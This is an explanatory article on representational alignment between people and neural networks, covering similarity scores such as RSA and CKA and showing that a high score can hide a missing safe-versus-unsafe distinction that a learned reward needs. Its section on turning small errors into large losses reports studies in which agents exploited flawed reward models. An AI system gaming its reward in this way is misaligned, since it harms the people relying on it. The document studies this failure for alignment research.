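# Overall similarity to human representations and agreement on the distinctions that determine reward

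## What does a score of similarity to human judgments measure?

Representational alignment is the extent to which two systems that process information, such as a person and a neural network, internally organise the same things in the same way. Cognitive scientists and neuroscientists have long measured it to compare people with one another, or brains with models of brains. It also matters to AI researchers because a system can only learn what people want in terms of its own internal description of the world, and it may learn the wrong thing if that description differs from theirs. The usual evidence of a match is a single number computed from people's judgments of how similar things are.

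A robot that tidies a kitchen might have a camera that records each image as several hundred thousand numbers, which give the colour of each point. Moving a knife ten centimetres in from the edge of the counter changes a few thousand of those numbers, but so does changing the lamp, so the raw image is a poor basis for telling a dangerous kitchen from a safe one. A neural network therefore turns the image into a shorter list of perhaps 500 numbers. This list is the *representation* of the scene, and the part of the network that produces it is the *encoder*. Each representation is a point in a space of 500 dimensions, so we can measure the distance between the representations of any two scenes.

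A *reward function* assigns every state of the kitchen a number for how desirable it is. A family with a toddler might give 1 to a kitchen with the knife in the drawer and −10 to one with the knife at the counter's edge. The robot then takes the actions that lead to the highest total reward. No family can write down a number for every state, so engineers have the robot estimate the function from how people demonstrate the task, push the robot's arm to correct it, or pick the better of two outcomes. The estimated function takes the representation of a state as its input, rather than the state itself.

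### From judgments to a table of distances

The most direct way to measure how similar items seem to people is to ask them to rate the similarity of every pair, say from 0 to 10. A set of n items has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so four items need six ratings and 120 items need 7,140. Subtracting a pair's average rating from 10 gives the distance between the two items.

One person's similarity rating of 7 may be another's 5, and people may have no conscious access to degrees of similarity at all. Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues (2022) point out in *Human alignment of neural network representations* that the odd-one-out task avoids both problems. In this task, a participant sees three images and picks the one that differs most from the other two. The researchers also used data from an arrangement task, in which twenty people moved 118 images around on a screen until the distances between the images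 reflected their similarities.

If someone who sees a triplet of a knife, a spoon and a towel removes the towel as the odd item, the knife and the spoon count as alike on that trial. *From photos to sketches*, a comparison of people and networks, defines the similarity of x and y as the share of trials showing both in which the participant removed the third item. *Dynamics of visual object coding within and across the hemispheres* (2025) uses distances instead. On each trial, the odd item gets a distance of 1 from each of the other two, which get a distance of 0 from each other, and each pair's score is its average distance over trials. That experiment had 36 images and so 630 pairs. With 21 participants and 400 trials each, every pair received about 40 codings. These participants judged which item looked different, and a separate group of 21 judged which was conceptually different, since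 what people count as similar changes with the context.

Counting of this kind breaks down for large collections. THINGS, a database of photographs of 1,854 nameable kinds of object, allows 1.06 billion different triplets. Hebart, Contier and colleagues (2023), in *THINGS-data, a multimodal collection of large-scale datasets for investigating object representations*, report 4.70 million choices by 12,340 people, which is less than half a percent of the total. Each pair of objects appears in only about eight of those trials on average, so they fitted a statistical model to fill in the table. The model gives every object a list of non-negative numbers and takes the inner product of two lists (multiply the matching numbers, then add up) as the similarity S of the two objects. For a triplet i, j, k, the probability that people leave i and j together is

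exp(S_ij) / [exp(S_ij) + exp(S_ik) + exp(S_jk)].

Fitting adjusts the lists of numbers until the pairs that people left together have a high probability. Sixty-six numbers per object were enough, and many of them have a plain meaning, such as "plant-related", "green" or "dessert".

People often disagree in these similarity judgments. In an earlier part of the same data, 25 people judged each of 1,000 triplets, and the best possible set of answers would have matched 67.22% of their choices, compared with a third for guessing. Hebart and colleagues also repeated some triplets to the same person after a short gap, and the corresponding ceiling within one person was about 86%. Memory probably raised that figure somewhat, but the difference is large. The human judgments in these tables therefore represent an average person, and comparing a model with them misses much of how people differ in what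 they find similar.

### Computing the score

A table of human distances is only one part of a similarity study. *Getting aligned on representational alignment* (Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023), a survey of the field, breaks a study into five parts that the researcher controls: the data, the two systems, the measurements taken from each system, the embeddings (vectors inferred from those measurements), and an alignment function that reduces everything to one number. For THINGS, the data are triplets of photographs, the systems are a crowd of online workers and a network, and the measurements are the workers' choices and the network's activations. The survey also separates three aims: measuring alignment, bridging two systems by mapping them into a shared space, and increasing alignment by changing one of them. The scores below are for measuring alignment, though some can also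 serve as training targets.

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) comes from neuroscience, where the problem was that an electrode recording from a monkey and a brain scan of a person have no units in common. Matching them unit by unit needs a mapping that is hard to establish, and *Representational geometry*, an article on the method, describes how a comparison of distance tables makes the mapping unnecessary. The procedure is short:

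1. Show both systems the same items.
2. For each system, enter the distance between every two items in a square table. *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* (2014) calls it a representational dissimilarity matrix; it is symmetric and has zeros on the diagonal.
3. Take the entries above the diagonal and correlate the two lists.

We can do this by hand with four kitchen items. Suppose people's ratings give the human distances below, and a toy encoder represents each item by two numbers: knife (1, 1), spoon (3, 1), towel (7, 1) and sponge (7, 4). The encoder's distance between spoon and sponge is √(4² + 3²) = 5, and the other distances are calculated the same way.

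| Pair | Human distance | Human rank | Model distance | Model rank | Difference in rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| knife–spoon | 2 | 1 | 2.0 | 1 | 0 |
| sponge–towel | 3 | 2 | 3.0 | 2 | 0 |
| spoon–sponge | 6 | 3 | 5.0 | 4 | 1 |
| spoon–towel | 7 | 4 | 4.0 | 3 | 1 |
| knife–sponge | 8 | 5 | 6.7 | 6 | 1 |
| knife–towel | 9 | 6 | 6.0 | 5 | 1 |

Studies often use Spearman's correlation, which compares ranks. The squared differences in rank add up to 4, so with six pairs the correlation is 1 − (6 × 4)/(6 × 35) = 0.89. Pearson's correlation, which uses the distances themselves, is 0.91. By either measure, the encoder looks fairly similar to humans.

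Linear CKA (centered kernel alignment) compares tables of inner products instead of distances. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, introduced it as a way to compare networks with each other. Write one system's representations as a table X with a row for each item and a column for each number in the representation, and the other system's as Y. The rows must match, but the columns need not. From each column subtract its mean. Then XXᵀ holds the inner product of every two items in the first system, and YYᵀ holds the same for the second. Multiply the two tables entry by entry and add up the results. This sum equals ‖YᵀX‖², where the double bars stand for the square root of the sum of all squared entries. Dividing by the size of each table gives

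CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖).

The score ranges from 0 to 1 and equals 1 when the two tables of inner products are proportional. Human choices are not vectors, so a comparison with people first needs an embedding, such as the 66-number lists, to use as Y.

A reported CKA value also needs more explanation than it usually gets. Cloos, Yang and Cueva (2024), in *A Framework for Standardizing Similarity Measures in a Rapidly Evolving Field*, examined the code behind five studies and found 12 versions of CKA, which differ in their inner product, statistical estimator and final rescaling. The versions gave widely different scores on the same two datasets, and there is no simple way to convert between them.

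Triplet agreement compares the model's choices with people's directly, without using the table. For each triplet that people judged, the researcher finds the two items whose representations are closest and counts the third as the model's odd one out. The score is the share of triplets on which people removed the same item. The highest score the data allow on THINGS is about 67%, so a score of 60% is only about seven percentage points below the maximum.

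The score also depends on how closeness is measured. Muttenthaler and colleagues use the cosine, which depends only on the angle between two vectors. *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels* (2025) and *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* (2025) use the inner product, which also grows with the vectors' lengths. The four kitchen items form four triplets. If the human answers follow from the human distances above, the toy encoder agrees with people on all four triplets when closeness means distance, on two when it means the inner product and on none when it means the cosine. These large differences are an artefact of tiny vectors that all lie on one side of the origin. The choice matters much less in real networks, where the 2022 study found that cosines nearly always did about as well as inner products,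 or better.

### What leaves a score unchanged

Rotating all of an encoder's vectors together about the origin preserves every distance, angle and inner product, so it changes none of the scores. This is sensible, because the order and orientation of a network's units are arbitrary results of training. Multiplying every vector by the same constant doesn't change the scores either. Shifting all the vectors by the same amount doesn't change CKA, or RSA if it uses ordinary distances, but it can change triplet agreement by cosine.

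Stretching a single direction can change the score. If we triple the second number of each kitchen item, the towel moves to (7, 3), the sponge moves to (7, 12), and the RSA score falls from 0.89 to 0.37. The vectors still hold the same information, since dividing the second number by three restores the old ones. Kornblith and colleagues argue that a score should change in such cases, because distances between items depend mostly on the directions in which the items spread out most. These directions are similar across networks trained from different starting points, and gradient descent learns along them first. They also prove that a score that stays the same under every reversible linear change gives the same result for all full-rank representations with at least as many numbers per item as there are items, which makes it useless for comparing them.

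The survey by Muttenthaler and colleagues describes two systems that encode the same two signals. In one, 99% of the neurons encode signal A and 1% encode signal B, and in the other the proportions are reversed. A linear regression from one to the other scores them as identical because each contains both signals in full, while RSA scores them as very dissimilar. Both results are correct, because regression measures what information is present and RSA measures how much of the representation that information takes up.

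All three scores are also averages over whatever items the researcher chose. Triplet agreement weights every triplet equally. RSA pools all pairs, and CKA sums products over all pairs, which gives more weight to items far from the average. In a full table for THINGS, each object appears in about 0.1% of the 1.7 million pairs, and each pair is a single entry, so a model can get a particular distinction wrong with almost no effect on its score.

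### Why reward learning needs the representation to be right

A robot's representation limits which rewards it can learn. If the encoder gives two states the same vector, every reward function built on it must give them the same reward, however many corrections people supply. If the vectors differ slightly, a reward function can still separate the states, but it needs a large weight on the small difference. *Aligning Human and Robot Representations* (Bobu, Peng and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the limit with a textbook example of a floor-sweeping robot. The robot's representation contains only the amount of dust collected, and it maximises its reward by dumping the dust out and sweeping it up again. A better reward would penalise adding dust to the floor, but the representation has no information about when that happens.

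A missing aspect also distorts what the robot learns about the aspects it has. Suppose a person pushes the robot's arm to keep a coffee mug upright, and the representation records the mug's distance from a laptop but not its tilt. The robot can attribute the push only to something its representation records, so it may infer that the person cares about the laptop. People give feedback based on their own representation of the task, but the robot interprets that feedback as if it were based on the robot's representation.

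Watching the robot's behaviour will not reliably expose such a mismatch. Two systems can behave identically in every test and still differ inside, much as two sorting algorithms produce the same list by different steps. This is why researchers are interested in comparing representations directly. The survey cautiously suggests that giving models a more human representational structure could at least provide a basis for more targeted work on values.

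Bobu and colleagues turn the idea into a definition. Let H(s) be the human's representation of a situation s and R(s) the robot's, each computed from what that party can observe. The alignment of R with H is

− min over F of Σ ‖F·R(s) − H(s)‖² − λ · dim(R).

F is a matrix, so F·R(s) is a linear prediction of the human representation from the robot's. The sum runs over all situations, and the error that remains under the best F is the *recovery error*. The last term is a penalty of λ for each number in the robot's representation. The replots of earlier experiments with this measure use a λ of 0.0001, so 10,000 extra numbers carry the same penalty as one unit of squared error.

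The recovery error penalizes a representation for missing relevant aspects of the task, and the penalty on dimension discourages it from including irrelevant ones. Raw camera images contain, at least in principle, everything relevant, but they also contain a great deal that is irrelevant. A reward learned from them can depend on the colour of the lamp because the lamp happened to be on during the demonstrations. A short list of hand-picked features leaves out more of the irrelevant detail but can miss relevant aspects. F is restricted to linear maps because a complicated map would take too many human labels to fit, and because people should be able to inspect the representation. The number of dimensions seems a crude measure of irrelevance, since a misleading dimension adds the same penalty λ as a useful one.

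This definition and the similarity scores can give different results for the same encoder. Tripling one coordinate of the kitchen items more than halves the RSA score but doesn't change the recovery error, because F can divide that coordinate by three. The human representation also differs between the two. H contains what a person attends to for a particular task, and in the replotted experiments it consisted of one to four features that the experimenters already knew. Outside such experiments, nobody can observe H directly. Similarity judgments are a practical substitute, but participants in the THINGS task weren't judging objects for a particular purpose, such as deciding which ones a toddler could safely pick up. The substitute is more suitable when the robot must serve many tasks. Bobu and colleagues note that H must then reflect what matters across all of them, and a broad table of similarities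 may come closer to that than a list of features for any one task.

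## How can a high score hide a missing safe-versus-unsafe distinction?

When people judge how similar two kitchens are without a particular purpose in mind, they may give safety little weight. A score based on those judgments then gives safety little weight too. A robot can therefore score high on overall similarity and still have no information about safety, as an example with ten features shows.

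Suppose people encode a kitchen by ten uncorrelated features. Nine describe things like the lighting, the clutter on the counter and the colour of the cupboards, and each has a variance of 1 across the kitchens in the test. (Variance is the average squared distance from the mean, so it measures how much a feature differs between kitchens.) The tenth feature is safety, with a variance of 0.25. Robot A's encoder contains the first nine features exactly as people encode them, but not safety. Robot B's encoder contains only safety.

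### The scores of the two robots

Let Y be the human table for n kitchens and X the robot's. Linear CKA is ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖). Let bᵢ be the variance of feature i in the human table and aᵢ its variance in the robot's, with aᵢ = 0 if the robot lacks the feature.

1. Each entry of YᵀX multiplies a human column by a robot column and adds up the products over all kitchens. For two different features the sum is zero, because they are uncorrelated. For the same feature it is n√(aᵢbᵢ).
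2. Squaring these entries and adding them gives ‖YᵀX‖² = n² Σ aᵢbᵢ.
3. In the same way, ‖XᵀX‖ = n√(Σ aᵢ²) and ‖YᵀY‖ = n√(Σ bᵢ²).
4. The n² cancels, which leaves

CKA = Σ aᵢbᵢ / (√(Σ aᵢ²) · √(Σ bᵢ²)).

The score is the cosine of the angle between the two lists of variances. The human list is nine 1s and a 0.25, so its length is √9.0625 = 3.010. Robot A's list is nine 1s and a 0, with length 3, so its score is 9 / (3 × 3.010) = 0.997. Robot B's score is 0.0625 / (0.25 × 3.010) = 0.083.

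If the reward depends on safety alone, these scores rank the robots in the wrong order. Robot B can express the reward exactly by multiplying its one number by a constant and adding another constant. None of Robot A's nine features is correlated with safety, so the best linear prediction from them gives every kitchen the average reward. A nonlinear function of the nine does no better if they are jointly independent of safety, which is a stronger condition than being uncorrelated with it.

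Real features are usually correlated. This hardly matters on the human side, because a rotation can make the columns of any table uncorrelated, and CKA doesn't change under rotation. Kornblith and colleagues give the general formula in terms of these rotated columns, called principal components. It reduces to the cosine above when both systems have the same principal components. The example does rely on two special assumptions, that safety is a component by itself and that nothing else in Robot A's encoder is related to it. If unsafe kitchens also tended to be cluttered, Robot A could learn to use clutter as a rough stand-in for safety.

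Robot A's score also depends on how large safety is in the human representation:

| Variance of safety | Score of Robot A | Score of Robot B |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.707 | 0.707 |
| 1 | 0.949 | 0.316 |
| 0.25 | 0.997 | 0.083 |
| 0.1 | 0.9994 | 0.033 |

If people saw safe and unsafe kitchens as very different, as in the top row, losing the distinction would lower Robot A's score by almost a third. So the argument applies only to distinctions that matter much more for the reward than for people's general sense of similarity.

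### Why small features hardly register

How much a missing feature lowers the score depends on the feature's variance, v, and the length of the human list, L. A robot that has every other feature scores √(1 − v²/L²), which is about 1 − ½(v/L)² when v is small compared with L. In the example, v/L is 0.083, and half its square is 0.0035, which is the gap between Robot A's score and 1. If a small feature's variance is halved, leaving it out lowers the score by only about a quarter as much.

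CKA weights each feature by the square of its variance because it compares tables of inner products. Each feature contributes to each table in proportion to its variance, and the comparison multiplies one table by the other. A feature with a quarter of another's variance therefore gets a sixteenth of the other's weight.

A third robot has safety and eight of the other features but lacks the lighting. Its score is √(8.0625/9.0625) = 0.943, below Robot A's 0.997. Someone choosing an encoder by its score would pick Robot A, even though the third robot can express the safety reward perfectly.

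Cloos, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains*, prove a closely related result for replacing a component with random noise of the same variance instead of dropping it. CKA then falls to about 1 − v²/L², twice the loss from dropping the component, because the noise also adds variance to the robot's table. In the kitchen example the score would be 0.993. Their formula closely predicted the scores on recordings of brain activity from five experiments on monkeys.

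Some other measures penalize a missing distinction more heavily. Angular Procrustes similarity rotates one representation to fit the other as closely as possible, then converts the remaining mismatch into a score between 0 and 1. It gives Robot A 0.89, which makes the loss of safety much easier to see. But it gives the robot that lacks the lighting 0.79, so the ranking is still wrong for a reward that depends on safety. No measure computed from the representations alone can fix this, because they contain no information about which feature the reward depends on.

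The score is also nearly the same for an encoder that lacks safety and one that encodes it weakly. Suppose Robot A encoded safety at a tenth of the human scale, giving safety a variance of 0.0025. Its CKA would rise by less than 0.0001. A reward function could then recover the distinction by giving safety ten times the usual weight, though limited feedback may not be enough to learn a weight that large.

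Cloos and colleagues also looked for such gaps in less artificial data, starting from random noise and adjusting it step by step to raise its CKA with recordings from monkeys. In one experiment, the monkeys saw coloured moving dots and reported either the colour or the direction of motion, depending on a cue. Classifiers decoded the cue less accurately from the optimised data than from the recordings, even when CKA was close to 1. As the score rose, the components with the most variance appeared first and those with little variance appeared much later. When the researchers replaced the recordings with random numbers that had the same variances, the components appeared at nearly the same scores, so the variances explain most of the effect.

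The experiment shows that a representation can score near 1 and still lose the cue, but the noise was adjusted only for the score. Networks trained to do something useful might keep more of the small components. However, in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021) found a similar insensitivity when they deleted components from a trained language model.

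Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024) also prove, in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*, that CKA equals the normalised average agreement between the best linear readouts of two representations, over random targets that vary independently from item to item. Robot A agrees with people on nearly all the variation that contributes to this average, but its readout for the single target "safety" is zero for every kitchen.

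### Unsafe states that are rare

Safety can have a small variance because unsafe kitchens are rare, even if people find each one strikingly different. Suppose kitchens have ten independent features, including safety, and each feature is +1 or −1, so that a difference in safety between two kitchens counts as much as a difference in any other feature. Suppose also that 1% of kitchens are unsafe and that each of the other nine features is split evenly.

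A feature of this kind has variance 4p(1 − p), where p is the share of kitchens with the less common value. The safety feature has variance 4 × 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0396, while the other features still have variance 1 each. Robot A's CKA is therefore √(9 / (9 + 0.0396²)) = 0.9999.

RSA gives a slightly lower score. The squared distance between two kitchens is 4 times the number of features on which they differ. Each evenly split feature differs in half of all pairs and adds 16 × ½ × ½ = 4 to the variance of the squared distances, so the nine together add 36. Safety differs in only 1.98% of pairs and adds 16 × 0.0198 × 0.9802 = 0.31. Pearson's correlation between Robot A's squared distances and the human squared distances is √(36/36.31) = 0.996.

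If all three kitchens in a triplet are safe, the safety feature adds nothing to any distance, so Robot A must give the same answer as people do. Its answers can therefore differ from theirs on at most 2.97% of random triplets (1 − 0.99³), the share that include an unsafe kitchen. Even in those triplets, the answer usually stays the same, because one feature out of ten rarely decides which two kitchens are closest. In a triplet with one unsafe kitchen, the safety feature raises the chance that this kitchen is the odd one out from 33% to 52%, if ties break evenly. That changes about 0.5% of all answers, or five in a test of 1,000 triplets, which would be too few to distinguish from the disagreements between people.

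| Share of kitchens that are unsafe | CKA without safety | RSA without safety | Triplets that can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.949 | 0.949 | 75% |
| 10% | 0.993 | 0.969 | 27% |
| 1% | 0.9999 | 0.996 | 3.0% |
| 0.1% | 0.999999 | 0.9996 | 0.3% |

CKA and RSA agree in the top row but not below it. Williams (2025), in *An Equivalence Between Representational Similarity Analysis and Centered Kernel Alignment*, traces such differences to centring. CKA centres its tables so that every row and column averages zero, while RSA usually compares distances without centring them. Williams proves that RSA on squared distances gives the same result as linear CKA once both distance tables are centred and compared by their cosine.

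Centring matters a great deal for rare states. Being unsafe adds the same amount to a kitchen's distance from nearly every other kitchen. This raises its whole row of distances, and centring removes most of that increase. What remains is mainly the similarity of unsafe kitchens to each other. In the 1% case, pairs of two unsafe kitchens supply 98% of safety's weight in CKA, although they make up only one pair in 10,000. RSA still counts the 1.98% of pairs in which one kitchen is safe and the other isn't. With an even split, all rows have the same average distance, so centring doesn't make the two scores differ.

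A small test set can leave out unsafe kitchens altogether. If 1% of kitchens are unsafe and a researcher draws 120 at random, there is a 30% chance that none of them is unsafe (0.99¹²⁰ = 0.30). In that case, Robot A's table is identical to the human one, and its CKA and RSA scores are exactly 1.

### How a small error becomes a large loss

A difference in the third or fourth decimal place of the score can matter, because the robot's mistakes may not stay as rare as they were in the test. A robot that maximises a learned reward changes which states occur. If an unsafe state has the same representation as an attractive safe one, both get the same learned reward, and the robot will seek them out equally.

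Suppose the kitchen robot carries knives between the counter and the sink, and each finished trip counts as one state. The family wants the trips to be quick and wants the robot to keep off the toddler's play mat. The true reward is minus the trip's duration in seconds, minus another 20 if the robot crosses the mat. Robot A's encoder represents a trip's duration but not whether the robot crossed the mat. In the training data, 1% of trips crossed the mat, and these were no faster or slower than the rest.

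The best reward that Robot A can learn is −(seconds) − 0.2, where 0.2 is the average penalty over all trips. This looks accurate on the training data, with an average error of 0.4 (0.2 on 99% of trips and 19.8 on the rest). If trip durations have a standard deviation of ten seconds, the learned and true rewards have a correlation of 0.98. For two random trips, the learned reward is higher for the better one at least 98% of the time.

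Now the robot has to choose between two routes:

| Route | Seconds | Crosses the mat | Learned reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 10 | yes | −10.2 | −30 |
| Long | 12 | no | −12.2 | −12 |

Robot A takes the short route every time and gets a true reward of −30 instead of −12. The difference of 18 is its *regret*, the reward it loses by acting on the learned function rather than the true one. One in a hundred training trips crossed the mat, but every trip on this errand does, so the average error of the learned reward rises from 0.4 to 19.8.

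A smaller training error doesn't necessarily reduce regret. If only 0.1% of training trips crossed the mat, the average error would fall to 0.04, but the robot would still choose the short route and its regret would still be 18. Making these trips even rarer would push the error arbitrarily close to zero without changing the regret. A low average error on the training data therefore can't guarantee low regret unless the data also cover the states the robot will reach once it optimises.

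Robot B would take the long route because its encoder represents the mat but not time. It has no regret on this errand, despite its very low similarity score. It would do badly at choosing between two safe routes of 12 and 60 seconds, because it couldn't tell them apart. Which robot has the better encoder therefore depends on the reward.

The same difficulty arises for language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model then learns to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey of the statistics of this method, Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out that a reward model can be accurate on average and still have large errors on the responses that optimisation favours. The optimised model may produce responses that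 were rare or absent in the comparison data. High accuracy on held-out comparisons does not rule out these errors, because those comparisons come from the distribution of responses before optimisation.

Experiments show that optimisation can turn errors in a reward into large losses, whatever the source of those errors. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), researchers trained a reward model for Atari games, froze it, and trained a new agent against it from scratch. The predicted reward rose during training while the game score fell sharply. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) reports that agents exploited a flawed reward even in cases where it had a strong positive correlation with the true one, and that more capable agents tended to score lower on the true reward. Neither experiment isolates a feature missing from the encoder.

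The usual remedies limit how far the optimised behaviour can move from the original. Liu and colleagues describe a penalty of τ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the new action probabilities differ from the old ones. The best policy under this penalty multiplies each action's old probability by exp(learned reward/τ), then rescales the results so they add up to 1. If the robot originally took the short route on 1% of trips, it would now take it on 7% with τ = 1, 36% with τ = 0.5 and 99.6% with τ = 0.2. A strong penalty keeps this unsafe route fairly rare, but it also stops the robot from adopting faster routes that are safe.

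Other safeguards are less effective when the encoder lacks the distinction. One is to train several reward models and avoid actions on which they disagree. If all of them use Robot A's encoder, each one gives a ten-second trip across the mat the same reward as a ten-second trip around it, so they disagree equally about the two trips. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends that developers inspect examples with extreme rewards. This is a sensible check on a reward model that extrapolates badly, but it would not flag the trip across the mat, because a reward of −10.2 is normal for a ten-second trip.

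### When the argument doesn't apply

Everything so far assumes a frozen encoder, but many reward models start from a pretrained language model that is trained further. Liu and colleagues describe the usual method, in which developers replace the model's last layer with one that outputs a single number, then train all the parameters together on people's comparisons. This feedback can change the representation itself. If the camera image shows the mat, a robot trained this way could learn to encode it, and the original encoder's similarity score would no longer describe the encoder in use.

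This weakens the argument considerably, but the feedback still has to include the right comparisons. When 1% of trips are unsafe, only about 20 in 1,000 random pairs contain one safe and one unsafe trip. Developers can try to choose more useful pairs, and the survey gives a standard formula for how much a comparison reveals about the weights of a linear reward:

information = σ(d)[1 − σ(d)] · ΔφΔφᵀ.

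Here Δφ is the difference between the two representations, d is the difference between their learned rewards, and σ(d) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵈ) is the predicted chance that people prefer the first item. For two trips that differ only in whether they cross the mat, Robot A's Δφ is zero, so the formula assigns the comparison zero information. A method that picks pairs by this formula would never show people this comparison, which could reveal the problem. If people are asked to compare the trips anyway, the model must predict a 50% chance for each, while people will nearly always choose the one that avoids the mat. A consistent error of this kind is good evidence that the encoder lacks something.

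The argument also fails if CKA is exactly 1 over all possible states. One representation is then a rotated, shifted and uniformly rescaled copy of the other, so every distinction people make is present at the right relative size, and any reward that is linear in the human representation is also linear in the robot's. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) defines perfect similarity more loosely, as two representations containing the same information about the input. A CKA of 1 over all states meets this definition, but so can a much lower score. For example, if a robot has all ten features of the original example, tripling the scale of the lighting feature lowers its CKA to 0.60 without removing any information.

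A score just below 1 can sometimes rule out a complete loss of the safe-versus-unsafe distinction. In the original example, an encoder can score at most 0.9965 if no linear readout can recover any of the variation in safety, so a higher score would show that a linear readout can recover at least a little of it. To use this limit, a researcher must already have identified safety as the feature to check and know its variance in the human representation. If 1% of kitchens are unsafe, the limit rises to 0.9999, and similarity data from people who often disagree seem far too noisy to establish a score that precisely.

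## Do similarity scores notice when a trained network loses something that matters?

Robots A and B are invented, and a real network might spread what it has learned so widely over its representation that any serious loss would lower the score. To check this, researchers need evidence of loss that doesn't come from the score. They usually get it from a *probe*, a simple classifier trained to predict one property from a frozen representation. If the probe becomes less accurate, the representation has lost some information about that property, or at least no longer holds it in a form that a simple classifier can use.

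In 2021, Ding and colleagues used probes to test the scores. They argued that a good score should be sensitive to changes that affect what a network can do, and specific, meaning that it shouldn't respond much to changes that make no difference.

### Deleting components from a language model

One test used a version of BERT, Google's 2018 language model, with 768 neurons per layer. The researchers deleted more and more of the last layer's principal components, starting with those that had the least variance. At each stage, they used a linear probe to distinguish positive sentences in film reviews from negative ones. On the full layer, the probe was right 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

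They compared CKA with Procrustes distance and PWCCA (projection-weighted canonical correlation analysis). Procrustes distance is the mismatch that remains after one representation is rotated to fit the other as closely as possible. PWCCA finds pairs of directions, one in each representation, along which the items' values correlate as strongly as possible. It then averages these correlations, giving more weight to directions that account for more of the layer's activity.

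Any deletion changes these measures a little, so the test needs a threshold. Two networks with the same design and training data still differ somewhat, because training starts from random weights. Ding and colleagues counted a deletion as detectable once it changed the representation by more than a new random start does.

| Measure | Share of components deleted before the change is detectable | Components left | Probe accuracy by then |
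|---|---|---|---|
| PWCCA | about 55% | about 350 | 75% |
| Procrustes | about 85% | about 115 | 70% |
| CKA | 97% | about 23 | 63% |

By the time CKA passes the threshold, the probe's advantage over guessing has fallen from 30 percentage points to 13. CKA weights components by the square of their variance, as in the kitchen example, so the few with the largest variance keep the score high.

The threshold is demanding, because someone who compares a network with an edited copy of itself could see a much smaller drop when nothing else differs. It is still realistic, since separately trained networks always differ by about that much, and a network and a person presumably differ by far more.

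PWCCA does best in the table, but it also responds strongly to changes that don't matter. Ding and colleagues compared layers within and across five pairs of BERT models that differed only in their random initialization. Layer 7 of one model should be close to layer 7 of the other, but PWCCA rated it as further from that layer than from any other layer of its own network. CKA did much better and distinguished the other model's layer 7 from layers 4 and 10 of the same model. Procrustes made this distinction only with a gap of four or five layers.

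### Comparing the scores with behaviour

To make these tests more systematic, Ding and colleagues collected sets of networks that differed in some respect and took the most accurate network in each set as a reference. For every other network, they calculated how much its accuracy and its representation differed from the reference's. If a measure tracks behaviour, the two differences should rise together. The table gives their rank correlations, where 1 means that both differences put the networks in the same order.

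| What varied | Behaviour | Procrustes | CKA | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer and random start | Sentiment probe | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Deleted components and random start | Sentiment probe | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Random start of fine-tuning | Misleading sentence pairs | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Random start of both training stages | Sentence pairs with antonyms | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| Random start of both training stages | Sentence pairs with numbers | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
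| Random start of an image classifier | Corrupted images | 0.06 | 0.04 | – |

The first two rows show that all three measures carry information about what a representation contains. CKA performs best when the networks differ in depth but falls behind when they differ in their small components.

The third row uses 100 copies of BERT trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They did about equally well on ordinary sentences, but their accuracy ranged from 0 to nearly 60% on pairs like "The judge was seen by the lawyer" and "The judge saw the lawyer", which share most of their words but not their meaning. The measures partly predicted these failures, even though the researchers calculated the distances using only ordinary sentences.

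This didn't carry over to the last three rows, which Ding and colleagues offer as a challenge set for future measures. On the pairs with numbers, the correlations at most layers were too small to distinguish from chance. This may be because accuracy varied less between these networks than between the 100 copies of BERT, which leaves less for a measure to predict. These rows are still relevant because they concern unusual inputs, and a robot that maximises a learned reward tends to end up in unusual states.

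Other comparisons are similarly mixed. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023), a survey, found little research on whether measures of representation track behaviour. In one experiment it describes, researchers deleted neurons from image classifiers, and CKA and Procrustes tracked the change in behaviour better than measures based on canonical correlation. *Data-Free Metrics Don't Work* (2026) examined networks damaged by resetting a layer to its weights from before training or filling it with new random ones. CKA distinguished the two kinds of damage, but it predicted the network's accuracy less well than two other measures, one of which was the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are.

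### Why a useful feature can have little variance

Ding and colleagues themselves removed the small components. Their result matters more because training often leaves some useful features with little variance. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, gave small networks 32 inputs, each 0 or 1, and trained them to answer two questions. The easy question was whether one particular input was 1. The hard one was whether an odd number of four other inputs were 1.

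The networks learned to answer both questions perfectly, even for inputs they hadn't seen in training. Both answers were linear readouts from the same layer. Yet *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a later discussion of the experiment, reports that the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance in that layer and the hard feature only about 5%.

Suppose each feature is a principal component by itself, the easy one with 50% of the variance and the hard one with 5%. A second network that lacked the hard feature but was otherwise identical would have a CKA of at least 0.995 with the first, by the formula from the kitchen example, although it could only guess at the hard question.

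Lampinen and colleagues also measured RSA between networks they had trained on different questions. A network that had learned both an easy and a hard feature looked very similar to one that had learned only the easy feature, and very different from one that had learned only the hard feature. Two networks that both computed hard features could even look less similar to each other than to a network that computed only easy ones. Using cosine distances instead of ordinary distances gave much the same results.

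They found two main causes. One is that networks tend to learn easy features first, and features learned early take up more of the representation. When the researchers taught the hard feature first, the gap narrowed but didn't close. The other is that there are more ways to compute a hard feature. For example, to determine whether exactly one of X and Y is true, one network might compute "X or Y, but not both", and another "X without Y, or Y without X". The two networks always give the same answer, but their intermediate steps put different items close together.

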